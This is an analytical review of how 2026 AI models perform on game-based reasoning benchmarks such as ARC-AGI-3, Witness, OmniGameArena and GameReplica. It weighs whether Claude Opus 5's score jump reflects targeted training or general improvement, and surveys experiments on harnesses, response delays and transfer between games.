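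ARC Prize is more optimistic about the link with mathematics. It argues that the proofs AI produced in 2026, including one of the Riemann hypothesis, draw on the same abilities as its games, namely finding goals, planning, remembering and exploring. That is plausible, but the newest models have improved at almost everything, so their success at both doesn't show that the same abilities are responsible.

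The foundation is now working on ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to release in the first quarter of 2027. In September it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI. By December it had settled on what it calls the invention gap, with tasks that require a new idea. The designers will have to decide when an idea counts as new, which is harder than checking whether a player has reached the last level.

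## Claude Opus 5 and the question of targeted training

The first large jump on ARC-AGI-3 came six weeks before GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 30.16% on the semi-private games. GPT-5.6 Sol had set the previous official record of 7.78% two weeks earlier. The result started an argument about whether Opus 5 reasoned better than earlier models or whether Anthropic had trained it for this kind of game.

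The size of Opus 5's gain depends on which model it is compared with. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Anthropic's larger Fable-class models had scored around 20%, which would make the gain about ten points. But Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5's direct predecessor, had scored only 1.52%. OpenAI blamed Sol's low score partly on the test's memory settings. Opus 5 scored higher than Sol at a lower cost, $20,700 for its run against $25,100 for Sol's, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

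### What ARC Prize saw in the replays

Opus 5 finished five public games that no model had finished before, four of them at least as efficiently as humans. ARC Prize attributed this to stronger logical reasoning, which let the model explore and plan with less help in unfamiliar games.

Its main example was ar25, the mirror game in which Opus 4.7 had got no further than the second level. Opus 5 finished all eight levels in 294 actions and scored 100%. According to an analysis that Anthropic included in the model's system card, Opus 5 did this by turning the picture into algebra. If a mirror stands at column *c*, a piece at column *x* has its reflection at column

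*x*′ = 2*c* − *x*.

With the mirror at column 31, a piece at column 20 has its reflection at column 42. If the piece moves three columns left, the reflection moves three columns right, to 45. To put the reflection on a target at column *t*, a player can move the piece to 2*c* − *t*, where *c* is the mirror's column, or leave the piece at column *x* and move the mirror to (*x* + *t*)/2. Opus 5 had a simple reflection equation by level 2. By level 8 it had extended it to two dimensions, sorted 60 targets into mirrored quadrants and calculated where every piece should go before moving any.

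The analysis came from a language model that read the transcript of this one game. Opus 4.8 had already understood the basic rule behind the reflection equations, which The Decoder describes as a first. In June, ARC Prize reported that Opus 4.8 recognised the mirror reflection by the fifth frame and finished the first level in 24 actions, while Opus 4.7 had needed 136. In July, for the first time, a model expressed the rule as an equation and extended it through the whole game.

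ar25 is also a public game, and Opus 5's knowledge cutoff is May 2026, so its training data could have included a published solution. But Opus 5 probably did not play from memory. On one level it tried out elaborate theories before it abruptly corrected itself, which a model that remembered the moves would have had no reason to do.

The 30.16% score is better evidence than any public replay because it comes from hidden games. MindStudio, a software company, writes that Opus 5 completed about 20% of the semi-private games and scored zero on another 20%. If so, the completed games account for up to two thirds of its score, and the model had become good at the simpler games but still failed many of the complex ones.

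### How practice on imitations could raise a hidden score

The Decoder also gives reasons to suspect targeted training. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. It could have paid people to label useful actions, failed attempts and recoveries in similar puzzles, and then used reinforcement learning to reward exploration and self-correction. None of this would have required access to the hidden games.

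The timing shows only that Anthropic had the opportunity for targeted training. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 also came out after the launch, though Anthropic had less time to prepare Opus 4.8. Three preview games had been public since the summer of 2025.

ARC Prize distinguishes task-specific from domain-specific overfitting. Task-specific overfitting cannot explain much of a score on the hidden games, because their mechanics are mostly different from those of the public games. Domain-specific overfitting can, because a developer who generates imitations can go far beyond the public games' mechanics. If the imitations are varied enough, some will resemble the hidden games by chance.

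Suppose each hidden game combines three mechanics, and the imitations cover a share *p* of all the mechanics the designers might use. If the mechanics are independent and equally common, a share *p*³ of the hidden games will contain only mechanics the model has practised.

| Mechanics covered in training | Hidden games with no new mechanic |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 51% |
| 90% | 73% |

In those games the model would still have to notice which mechanics were present and how they fit together, but it would not have to discover them from scratch, which is what ARC Prize intends its games to require. This is why *ARC-AGI-3* argues that enough practice on generated tasks can greatly reduce or even remove the need to adapt during the test.

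"Overfitting" is a slightly odd word for this, because it usually means that a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, and here the model also does well on new games. The problem arises only when people treat the score as a measure of how the model handles situations its developers did not prepare it for.

Making imitations of ARC-AGI-3 is feasible. Guanghan Ning, a researcher at Fleet AI, built a set of puzzle games with ARC Prize's public software kit, and an automated pipeline generated most of them. A large AI company could do the same on a much bigger scale.

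ARC Prize can keep this kind of preparation off its official leaderboard only when it is in the harness. It can exclude an entry whose prompt includes the advice "test each key once, then look for a goal", but it cannot see whether a developer has trained the same habit into the model.

Another defence is to hide the format of the test as well as its contents. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* describes a set of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game that the research group refuses to name, so that developers have less to imitate. ARC Prize could not hide the format of its games and still let the public play them.

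### The colour code and what companies have disclosed

ARC Prize has published one piece of evidence for its view that frontier models had learned ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in this way, whether or not their developers intended it. In those tests, the model gets grids of digits and must infer the rule that turns one grid into another. People who take the tests on the website see each digit as a colour. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colours, yet the model's reasoning included "Target is Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the correct colours for those digits.

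This is strong evidence that Gemini had seen ARC material. A model that invented its own colours for the ten digits would match both of these about once in 90 tries, and Gemini had no obvious reason to mention colours. But the tasks had been on the internet since 2019, so Gemini could have learned the colour code from ordinary web pages. The slip does not show that Google trained on generated imitations, or how much the exposure helped. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year's competition, calls the wider problem "knowledge-dependent overfitting".

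Researchers could look for the same sign in ARC-AGI-3, where the model also gets colour codes. In ARC Prize's June example, Opus 4.8 wrote that "Blue" had moved left and "Orange" right. If the prompt contained no key to the colours and the names were correct, Opus 4.8 had probably seen material about ARC-AGI-3 as well. ARC Prize has not reported whether anyone checked for this.

Companies have openly trained on the earlier tests. When OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, François Chollet announced that OpenAI had trained it on the public training set (quoted in Willison, 2024). The rules allowed this, because ARC Prize had published the set for that purpose.

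Anthropic first reported that it had trained Claude Opus 4.5 only on the same training set, but corrected this in the model's system card in November 2025. It had mixed the public training and test tasks together and trained on a new split of both, though not on the semi-private tasks used for the official score. The correction shows that a company can be mistaken about its own training data, and outsiders could not have found the error.

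ARC-AGI-3 has no training set, and ARC Prize describes its public games as a demonstration. The custom that made o3's preparation acceptable therefore does not clearly apply to ARC-AGI-3.

Anthropic has disclosed much less for Opus 5. The model's system card describes the training data in the same general terms as Fable 5's. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) adds broad types of text, such as software code, mathematical data and prompts used in reinforcement learning. Practice games could fall under several of these categories. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, concludes in its *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's summaries mostly describe the data at a high level.

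In the system card, Anthropic writes that it did not specifically train Opus 5 for cyber tasks, and that any skill there probably comes from general improvement. The section on ARC-AGI-3 contains no such statement. The omission is only weak evidence of targeted training, because Anthropic had safety reasons to discuss cyber training and no similar reason to discuss puzzle games.

### Ning's first test and Kamradt's reply

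Ning's benchmark, Witness, offered an outside check. It is named after *The Witness*, a 2016 game in which the player draws lines through grids and has to work out what makes a line acceptable. In July, Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, a statistical tie with Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3. Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3.

In one game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thought training on genre-specific data would produce this pattern, though he acknowledged that Witness could not identify what data Anthropic had used.

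In the first game, Opus 5 stated the rules before moving, which suggests that it already knew the puzzle. It could have learned the rules from ordinary guides, since *The Witness* is a well-known game, just as Claude learned the order of the gyms in *Pokémon Red*.

ARC Prize's president, Gregory Kamradt, replied that a puzzle with familiar mechanics may not test novelty, and that one bad result on an unusual game could be an isolated regression. Opus 4.8 had also outscored Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall.

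Ning's later data support Kamradt on the second point. Opus 4.8's average score over 17 games had a standard deviation of 4.3 points across runs. If its results on different games vary independently, its score on one game would have a standard deviation of roughly 18 points. The older model's lead on a single game therefore means very little.

Ning then clarified that Opus 5 had improved more broadly on Witness, though by far less than on ARC-AGI-3. He compared this to the history of coding tests. Companies first mastered small benchmarks such as HumanEval and then programming contests, and eventually built useful coding agents. He expects developers to train hardest for ARC-AGI-3 at first, and he expects models to handle a wider range of abstract tasks as researchers add unusual cases. On this view, the two explanations for Opus 5's score are compatible, because targeted training can be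 an early step toward a more general skill.

### Witness in detail

The full account came out in September. In *Witness*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe 22 training games, eight public validation games and 17 private test games. Each private game has 20 levels. The first five teach the rules on small grids, and the rest mostly test planning on larger ones.

In each level, the player draws a path from a start cell to a goal cell and submits it. If the path breaks a hidden rule, the game rejects it and highlights the cells at fault, and the player has to infer the rule from these rejections. Unlike in ARC-AGI-3, the model knows from the start that it must reach the goal cell, so Witness tests the discovery of rules but hardly tests the discovery of goals. If Opus 5 had become much better at working out a game's goal, the improvement would largely not show in its Witness results.

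Most of the rules are new. Two independently written programs must agree on which paths a rule allows, and removing the rule must make more paths valid. The pipeline also compares each rule with those already in the collection. It rejected 97% of the candidate levels, mainly because random play could solve them or they had too many solutions.

The score uses ARC-AGI-3's formula, and the baseline comes from members of Ning's team who had not seen the rules. The team's harness gives models a labelled text drawing of the board, a record of recent attempts and a memory for rules, but no way to run code. A run ends at the first level the model fails to solve. Each model played each private game five times.

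| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Witness, first five levels | Witness, all 20 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 22.8 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 23.0 | 3.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | about 20% | 36.4 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 30.6 | 9.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 27.6 | 11.3 |

Ning and colleagues use the first five levels as their main measure, on which Opus 5 scores only about a third higher than Opus 4.8. Over all 20 levels, its score is five times as high. It solved 405 of 1,700 levels, twice as many as Opus 4.8. ARC-AGI-3 also scores whole games and gives later levels more weight, so the 20-level score is the closer comparison. The five models rank in the same order on both benchmarks, although the gaps between the top three on Witness are small compared with the variation between runs.

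This weakens the original case for targeted training, since much of the apparent mismatch between the two benchmarks comes from looking only at the early levels. It also suggests that Opus 5 improved more at planning with known rules than at finding them. In a separate test on the public validation games, Opus 5 scored 59.9 on the first five levels by itself, 63.6 with general advice and 97.8 when the prompt stated the rules. The language model that analysed ar25 had similarly concluded that Opus 5 was extremely reliable once it understood a game.

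A second comparison suggests a more specific improvement. Ning and colleagues replaced the labelled drawing with the raw 64-by-64 grid, then tried a minimal harness like ARC Prize's.

| What the model got | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full harness | 22.8 | 30.6 |
| Full harness with the raw grid | 11.0 | 30.3 |
| Minimal harness | 3.3 | 11.3 |

Opus 4.8 lost half its score when it had to interpret the raw grid, while Opus 5 lost almost nothing. ARC-AGI-3 requires models to read this kind of grid, so better reading probably explains a good part of the jump in July. Opus 5 also did better on the static grids of ARC-AGI-2, scoring 88.3% at high effort against 72.1% for Opus 4.8.

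Practice on imitations of ARC tasks would produce this improvement, but so would better handling of structured data in general. Researchers could test which explanation is right by giving both models the same puzzle in a layout that no ARC test uses, such as a list of objects with coordinates or a grid of hexagons. If Opus 5 lost its advantage, that would suggest the improvement came from practice with the ARC format.

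Even with the minimal harness, Opus 5 scored a little over three times as high as Opus 4.8 on Witness, compared with about 20 times as high on ARC-AGI-3. Targeted training could explain the difference, but ratios between scores this close to zero are unstable, and the minimal-harness scores cover only the first five levels.

The gain on Witness cannot rule out targeted training either, because Witness is too similar to ARC-AGI-3. Both use the same grid size and software kit, and Ning and colleagues found that training one model on some hidden-rule games slightly raised its scores on others. Results outside games are better evidence. On AutomationBench, which tests office workflows where the agent must search for the right software functions, Opus 5 scored 26.0% on private tasks, against 17.0% for Opus 4.8 and 17.4% for Fable 5. On Toolathlon, another test of tool use, Opus 5 scored less than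 one point higher than Opus 4.8.

Opus 5 therefore got better at unfamiliar tasks, including some that look nothing like ARC-AGI-3. Targeted training may also have raised its score, perhaps by teaching it to read the grids, but the public evidence does not establish this.

### Whether ability follows training

In its paper, ARC Prize also offers a broader explanation of what is often called jagged intelligence, where AI is excellent at one task and poor at a similar one. It argues that models reason well when their training covered the domain well and the domain gives exact feedback on whether an answer is right. On this account, the unevenness follows from what developers trained the models on. ARC Prize contrasts this with human reasoning, which it says is not bound by knowledge of a domain. That is too strong, since people also solve the same logic puzzle far more often when it concerns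 a familiar situation, such as checking whether drinkers are old enough.

The 2026 scores fit part of the claim. In ARC Prize's *Results*, models that did equally well on ARC-AGI-2 often have noticeably different scores on ARC-AGI-3. If one general ability determined results on all of ARC Prize's tests, their ARC-AGI-3 scores should be similar too.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
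| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September | 89.2% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 81.7% | 2.6% |

Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small are about two points apart on the older test, but Sonnet leads by 70 points on the newer one. Some of that gap may come from the harness, because the list does not mark which harness produced each score. For example, the 97.7% listed for Claude Fable 5.2 must come from the provider adapter, since the model scored about 80% on the standard harness. The adapter raised Gemini 4 Argon's score by 48 points, so it could account for much of Sonnet's lead.

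Haiku 5.5 scored under 3%, which is harder to reconcile with a simple version of the claim. Anthropic released it nine days after Sonnet 5.5, so if the company had a large stock of practice games, it could have used them for both. Perhaps Anthropic did not train its smallest model on them. Or practice may help only a model that is already capable enough, in which case training data cannot be the whole explanation. In an experiment by Ning and colleagues, the same training helped a larger model but not a smaller one.

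The claim is also easy to defend after the fact, because one can explain any failure by saying that the model's training did not cover the domain, and any success by saying that it did. Scores on hidden ARC-AGI-3 games rose from under 1% to nearly 100% within six months. In March, one would have taken such a rise as evidence that models can reason beyond what they know. ARC Prize itself called Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization". Without an independent measure of what the training covered, the scores are consistent with both generalization and training that covered the domain.

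Results on Witness at least show that performance is still uneven. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with its own memory features, but solved only 23% of the levels on Witness with Ning's harness. Part of that gap comes from the harness and from the rule that a run ends at the first failure, which leaves many levels untried. Ning and colleagues also do not report how far untrained people get, so the score may be low partly because the later levels are hard for anyone.

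Both benchmarks give exact feedback, so by ARC Prize's account the difference should come from coverage. If that is right, and companies train on the games that Ning and colleagues have published for Witness, scores on its private games should rise quickly, while scores on a third set of puzzles that nobody trains for should rise much more slowly. If scores on the third set rose just as quickly, the account would be wrong, or at least much less complete than ARC Prize suggests.

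## Newly released and newly made games

Witness has new rules, but its grids look much like those of ARC-AGI-3. Other tests differ more from that format. Some use commercial games released after a model's knowledge cutoff, and others use games that researchers built so that no model's training data could cover them. Many of these games run in real time or in three dimensions, so a model with the right plan can still fail because it misreads the image or responds too slowly.

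### VideoGameBench and its near-zero scores

*VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to test models on many games. The researchers chose ten, including *Doom II*, *Civilization* and *Kirby's Dream Land*, and kept the names of three secret. The model got screenshots, a description of the controls and the objective, and a notepad, but no overlays and no data from the game's memory. The researchers measured progress by checking whether images of level endings, taken from YouTube walkthroughs, appeared during play.

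Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tied for the best score, 0.48%. Each reached the first checkpoint of *Kirby's Dream Land*, which is worth 4.8% of that game, and scored zero on the other nine games. The secret games were included to test whether models can adapt to games they don't know. The models also scored zero on *Doom II*, which they had surely read about, so the results don't show how unfamiliarity affects performance.

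Zhang and colleagues blamed much of the failure on slow answers, because the screen had often changed by the time a model chose an action. They made a second version that pauses the game while the model thinks, and the best score tripled to 1.6%. But the models would have got the same score even if pausing had not helped them, because the second version has only three test games. One of them is *Kirby's Dream Land*, and a score of 4.8% on that game and zero on the other two averages exactly 1.6%.

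These scores describe models from early 2025. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) reports scores for newer models on short tasks in Game Boy games. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the best average, at 49.3%. The models were fairly good at using menus but often failed to walk up to an object or a character and interact with it. In *Deja Vu*, a point-and-click adventure, no model succeeded at more than 22% of the tasks. A share of short tasks can't be compared with a share of whole games, and the models tested include small, cheap ones such as GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku. Still, the results suggest that basic movement remained difficult for many models well after some had finished Pokémon games.

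### One win in Slay the Spire 2

In *Slay the Spire*, the player climbs a tower and fights monsters with cards drawn from a shuffled deck. After most fights the player adds a card to the deck, and a single defeat ends the run. The sequel, which has daily challenges with randomised conditions, came out after GPT-5.6 Sol's knowledge cutoff. OpenAI reports that the model won one of these challenges when Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, had it play in the coding software Codex.

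Because of the randomness, Sol could not have copied its moves from a walkthrough. But strategy advice for the first game, such as when to leave a card out of the deck, can still apply to the second. Many of the original cards return, and the player still spends a few points of energy per turn on cards and can see what each enemy is about to do. The new cards have their effects printed on them. Sol therefore had to plan with unfamiliar combinations but hardly had to discover any rules, whereas discovering rules is the main difficulty in ARC-AGI-3.

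A single win is also weak evidence of how often the model would win. If Sol won one daily challenge in ten, it would have a 52% chance of winning at least once in a week of daily attempts. OpenAI's post doesn't report the number of attempts, the difficulty, or whether the model could look up guides to the sequel online. The win does show that Sol can sometimes get through a whole run, which takes dozens of sensible decisions in a row.

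Epoch AI, the research group behind the Mystery Game Puzzles, streamed Sol beating the first *Slay the Spire*. This is weaker evidence of how well Sol plays new games, since there are plenty of guides to the first game. It is better evidence of how well Sol can control a game, because Sol played through Codex's computer-use feature, as a person would with a mouse and keyboard.

Earlier models were very bad at this. In *StarBench*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had three of them fight battles in *Honkai: Star Rail*, a turn-based role-playing game. When the models had to choose where to click from a screenshot, they lost every boss fight, mostly because they clicked in the wrong place. The game waits for the player, so they did not lose because they were slow. When other software located the characters and read the on-screen text for them, GPT-4o mini won all its attempts against four of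 the five bosses. Once the software handled the clicking, even random choices beat the easiest boss a quarter of the time. In AI Village's *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants*, seven agents with ordinary Linux computers had a week to finish as many games as they could, and finished none.

Memory settings also matter in card games. Epoch AI runs a benchmark based on a campaign card game, where a model can complete up to 21 objectives over five in-game days. When compaction shortens the record by summarizing it, the model can keep specific facts only in its notes. Epoch AI found that only Anthropic's Fable models benefit much from a longer record before each summary, so it allows only those models a longer one.

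OpenAI adds that Sol beat the first stages of *Baba Is You* in a test by Piotr Migdał and Piotr Grabowski. In this puzzle game, the rules are words on the board. If the player pushes a word out of the sentence "WALL IS STOP", walls no longer block the way. To play well, a model has to treat the rules as something it can change, which few games require. But *Baba Is You* came out in 2019, and its first stages are designed to teach this idea. OpenAI listed these successes to contrast with Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3, so they are not a random sample of the model's results in games.

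### Twelve games built for testing

Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of sequels in *OmniGameArena* by building twelve new 3D games. Seven are for one player, three set two models against each other, and two require two copies of the same model to cooperate. To check that the games were unfamiliar, the researchers showed screenshots to a frontier model. It recognised none of the games but correctly described how half of them worked. For three older benchmarks, it could describe how every game worked.

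The researchers treat that 50% as a possible leak of memorised rules, but it may just reflect common sense. The new games belong to established genres, so anyone can infer most of what they need to know from a picture of a character on a platform with obstacles and a finish line.

Each model played each game five times without advice. GPT-5.5 led in four of the seven solo games but averaged only 43% of the maximum score across all seven. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 84% in a game about finding hidden triggers on a map, where the next best model scored 60%. Opus 4.6 also beat the newer Opus 4.7 in five of the seven games. NitroGen, a system trained on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games, averaged about 5%.

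Four of the models then played two of the games for ten more rounds. After each round, each model read the records of its play and rewrote a short page of advice for itself. A separate judge model rejected advice that merely recorded the map's layout. The models' weights stayed fixed, so any improvement had to come from the advice.

In one of these games, LastStand, the player stands on a platform whose tiles turn red and fall away, and the score is the share of the time limit the player survives. In their best rounds, the models scored 54 to 70 percentage points higher than they had without advice. But both Opus models had lost 40 to 52 of those points by the last round, so more practice did not steadily improve their scores.

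The gains in SharedFloor, a cooperative game about filling orders, were only 2 to 8 points. GPT-5.5 gained 2 points, which is about what luck alone would produce when researchers pick the best of ten rounds, given how much its scores varied. The gains in LastStand are far too large to be explained by this kind of luck.

Lin and colleagues also tried the best advice on altered versions of the games. In one altered version of LastStand, connected groups of tiles fall together. Opus 4.6 had improved its score more than fivefold on the original by learning to stand still unless its own tile turned red. On the altered version, this advice cut its score by 72%, because the safe spot disappeared along with the tiles around it. GPT-5.5 had learned to move a little and then look again, which improved its score less on the original but raised it by 79% on the altered version.

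Testing models on altered versions of a game is a useful addition to a test of new games, because two players can improve at the same game for very different reasons. The Opus models had found a trick that suited one version, while GPT-5.5 had learned a habit that also worked in another. The SharedFloor advice, mostly about dividing up the work, helped all four models in every altered version. However, those versions only moved the workbenches and items, so they were an easier test of whether the advice was general.

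### Rebuilding a game from the outside

A player can win a game without understanding it well, as Opus 4.7 did on the first level of ka59. *GameReplica* (Qiao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests understanding more directly by giving a coding agent two hours with a web game that it can only click on, type into and screenshot. The agent has to write down the rules it finds and program a working copy. The benchmark has 25 games at five levels of difficulty.

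Language models grade how well the written rules match the real ones, whether the copy's code follows the real rules, and how much the copy looks like the original.

| Model | Written rules | Rules in the code | Looks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.2% | 67.4% | 93.1% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 26.6% | 39.4% | 62.8% | 43.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.0% | 22.6% | 45.0% | 27.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.2% | 7.6% | 26.4% | 12.8% |

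All six models in the study reproduced the games' looks better than their rules. This is expected because a single screenshot shows most of what a game looks like, but a player has to lose to see what happens after a loss. The size of the gap is less meaningful because the graders used separate checklists for looks and rules. The models also scored higher for the rules in their code than for the rules they wrote down. They evidently programmed some rules without listing them, so the scores for written rules in the first column understate what they had worked out.

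The games are existing ones, including *Sokoban*, *Connect Four* and the Tower of Hanoi, and a model that recognises one can program most of it from memory. The harder levels add mechanics such as locks, limited resources and step limits, which the agent has to discover by playing. Opus 4.8 lost less than 5% of its score between the easiest and hardest levels, while the four weakest models lost 33% to 63%, so Opus probably did more than recall the standard rules.

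Most of the weaker models' failures began before they had written any code. The most common was an unusual perception failure, in which the models wrote scripts to decode the screenshot files pixel by pixel instead of looking at the pictures. This accounted for 36 of the 60 Deepseek-Flash failures that the researchers analysed.

All six models ran in Claude Code, which Anthropic built for its own models, and this may have contributed to Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 did nearly as well in OpenAI's Codex, with 68.3%, so its result did not depend on Anthropic's software. But Qiao and colleagues did not run GPT-5.5 in Codex, where it might have narrowed the gap.

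### What slow answers cost

Many of these benchmarks pause the game while a model thinks. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this for 34 browser games, including *Pac-Man*, *Tetris* and *Wordle*. It sets 170 tasks, allows each player 100 actions per task, and reads the score from the game's internal variables. Models use either the mouse and keyboard or named commands such as "jump". Claude Sonnet 4.6 made almost the same progress both ways, 38.3% and 39.3%, so turning a command into the right key press was not its main problem.

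The best model in the study, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 21.2% of the tasks. A student who had never played the games completed 55.3%, and another who had practised completed 77.1%. This human baseline is limited because it includes only one person at each level of experience, and the models predate those that did well on ARC-AGI-3. Slow answers cannot explain the gap, because the games paused while the models responded. Unfamiliarity cannot explain much of it either, since the models must have been trained on a great deal of text about *Tetris* and *Pac-Man*. The models were comparatively good at games of strategy and symbols, and worst at open-ended games and simple tasks that depend on timing.

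Ouyang and colleagues also ran two Qwen models without pausing the games while the models thought. The models completed about 16% of tasks, compared with 13% when the games were paused. Each run of 100 actions also covered a longer stretch of play, so the increase doesn't mean that time pressure helped.

*OmniGameArena* has a cleaner test of speed because it excludes internet delays. The researchers pause the game while the model reasons, then run it for the same length of time before carrying out the model's action. The table gives scores without and with this reasoning delay for three solo games: MonsterShoot (a shooting game), SoloCraft (a delivery game) and LastStand.

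| Model | MonsterShoot | SoloCraft | LastStand |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46% → 6% | 25% → 5% | 42% → 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36% → 18% | 23% → 8% | 15% → 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% → 14% | 8% → 4% | 15% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% → 12% | 12% → 7% | 14% → 15% |

GPT-5.5 fell from first place to last in the shooting game. It took about 16 seconds per decision, against four to seven for the others, so its targets had moved by the time it fired. In the delivery game, it had time for only eight actions instead of 43, though each action earned about as many points as before. In LastStand, the delay helped some models, because standing still is a good strategy there and a slow model moves less.

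The effect of slow answers therefore depends on the game. The delay accounts for 41 of the 94 points that GPT-5.5 missed in the shooting game and 20 of the 95 it missed in the delivery game. The model missed the remaining points even with unlimited time to think, though nobody has reported how close to the maximum a person would get.

### What an unexplained switch revealed

*Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) uses mazes in which researchers can add or remove one mechanism at a time to find out what else goes wrong. The mazes have no clock. The model receives a view of the whole maze from above, the six possible actions and the goal, but no explanation of what the objects do. The player opens a door by standing next to it with the matching key and using an action called "toggle", and opens a gate by standing on a switch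 and using the same action.

GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of the 50 mazes, Claude Opus 5.5 solved seven and Opus 4.8 solved four. No model solved any of the 35 mazes that contain a switch. Astra tried 63 times to pick up a switch, as if it were a key, and used "toggle" on the gates, as if they were doors. It never used "toggle" while standing on a switch.

The study concludes that the models cannot discover what an unfamiliar object does. That is hard to reconcile with Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, where it had to make such discoveries constantly. Limited memory may explain part of the discrepancy. In the maze test, the model received its last three screenshots and a summary of events, but no record of its earlier reasoning. For Opus 5.5, 472 of 2,599 prompts were identical to the one before. A model that receives the same prompt twice can't tell that its last attempt failed, so it is unsurprising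 that it repeated the attempt.

The low scores are also partly due to difficulty with perception, because the main test gave models only a picture. In a pilot, three models, including Opus 4.8, each played 15 other mazes, and the researchers compared 12 ways of presenting them. The models succeeded in 27 of 45 attempts with a picture and a text description of the current state, but in only five with the picture alone. The researchers chose the picture alone for the main test because they wanted models to infer the effects of their actions from what they saw.

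The pilot also gives some reason to doubt that the main obstacle is discovering how the mechanisms work. When the prompt explained each mechanism, the models succeeded in 25 of 45 attempts, no more than without the explanation. But perhaps few of the pilot mazes had switches. The direct test would be to explain the switch to Astra and run the 35 mazes again. If Astra still failed, the problem would be in seeing or remembering. Having people try the mazes would also help, since the study has no human baseline. So would adding a second unfamiliar mechanism, in case players find the switch hard to recognise.

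### Do the rankings agree with ARC-AGI-3?

Five models have both an official ARC-AGI-3 score and scores for all seven solo games in *OmniGameArena*. The second column shows each model's average score across those seven games, which were paused while the model was thinking.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 | *OmniGameArena*, solo games |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | 43.4% |
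| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.40% | 37.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.20% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | 28.9% |

The same three models score highest on both tests, and Opus 4.6 scores higher than its successor on both. This is only weak evidence that the tests measure something in common. With five models, the top three would match by chance one time in ten, and ARC-AGI-3 scores this low can depend on one or two levels.

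The rankings also agree when models are further apart. Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 at rebuilding games and on ARC-AGI-3, and Astra beats Opus 4.8 in the mazes and on ARC-AGI-3. But newer models tend to do better at most things, so this is weak evidence too.

The scores themselves agree much less. Opus 4.8 made faithful copies of 88% of the games in *GameReplica*, after working out at least some of the rules by playing, but scored 1.5% on ARC-AGI-3. It had familiar puzzles, a coding agent's tools and two hours to experiment freely in *GameReplica*. ARC-AGI-3 offered none of these, and every wasted move lowered the model's score.

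Time pressure can also change how models rank. GPT-5.5 scored twice as high as GPT-5.4 on ARC-AGI-3. It also beat GPT-5.4 in the shooting game when the game waited for the player, but did less than half as well when its thinking time counted. ARC-AGI-3 always waits for the player, so its ranking is a poor guide to which model would do best in a game that doesn't.

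## Experiments that train on some games and test on others

Companies do not disclose which games, if any, they train their frontier models on, so the argument over Claude Opus 5 remained unresolved. Researchers who train a model themselves know what they trained it on and can measure how that training affects its performance on other games and on tasks unrelated to games. Most use small models with public weights, because outsiders cannot retrain a frontier model.

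### Comparing a model with its untrained self

In the basic design, researchers train a base model on one set of games, A, and test it on another set, B, that it has never played. They give the base model the same tests. If S(model, B) is a model's score on B, the gain on B is

Δ(B) = S(trained model, B) − S(base model, B).

The share of the improvement that carried over is Δ(B) divided by Δ(A), the gain on the training games. If training adds 20 points on A and 5 on B, a quarter carried over. Researchers can calculate the same share for tasks outside games.

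A high score on the test games is weak evidence that the training helped unless the base model's score is also known, since a strong model might have played those games well anyway. It also helps to train the same base model a similar amount on something else, such as mathematics. If that raises the score just as much, the gain did not depend on game training.

A model may already know something about a game that the experiment did not train it on. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) found that in *Ace Attorney*, a courtroom game, models did better the more closely their output resembled transcripts that fans had posted online. The link disappeared when the researchers masked names and paraphrased the text.

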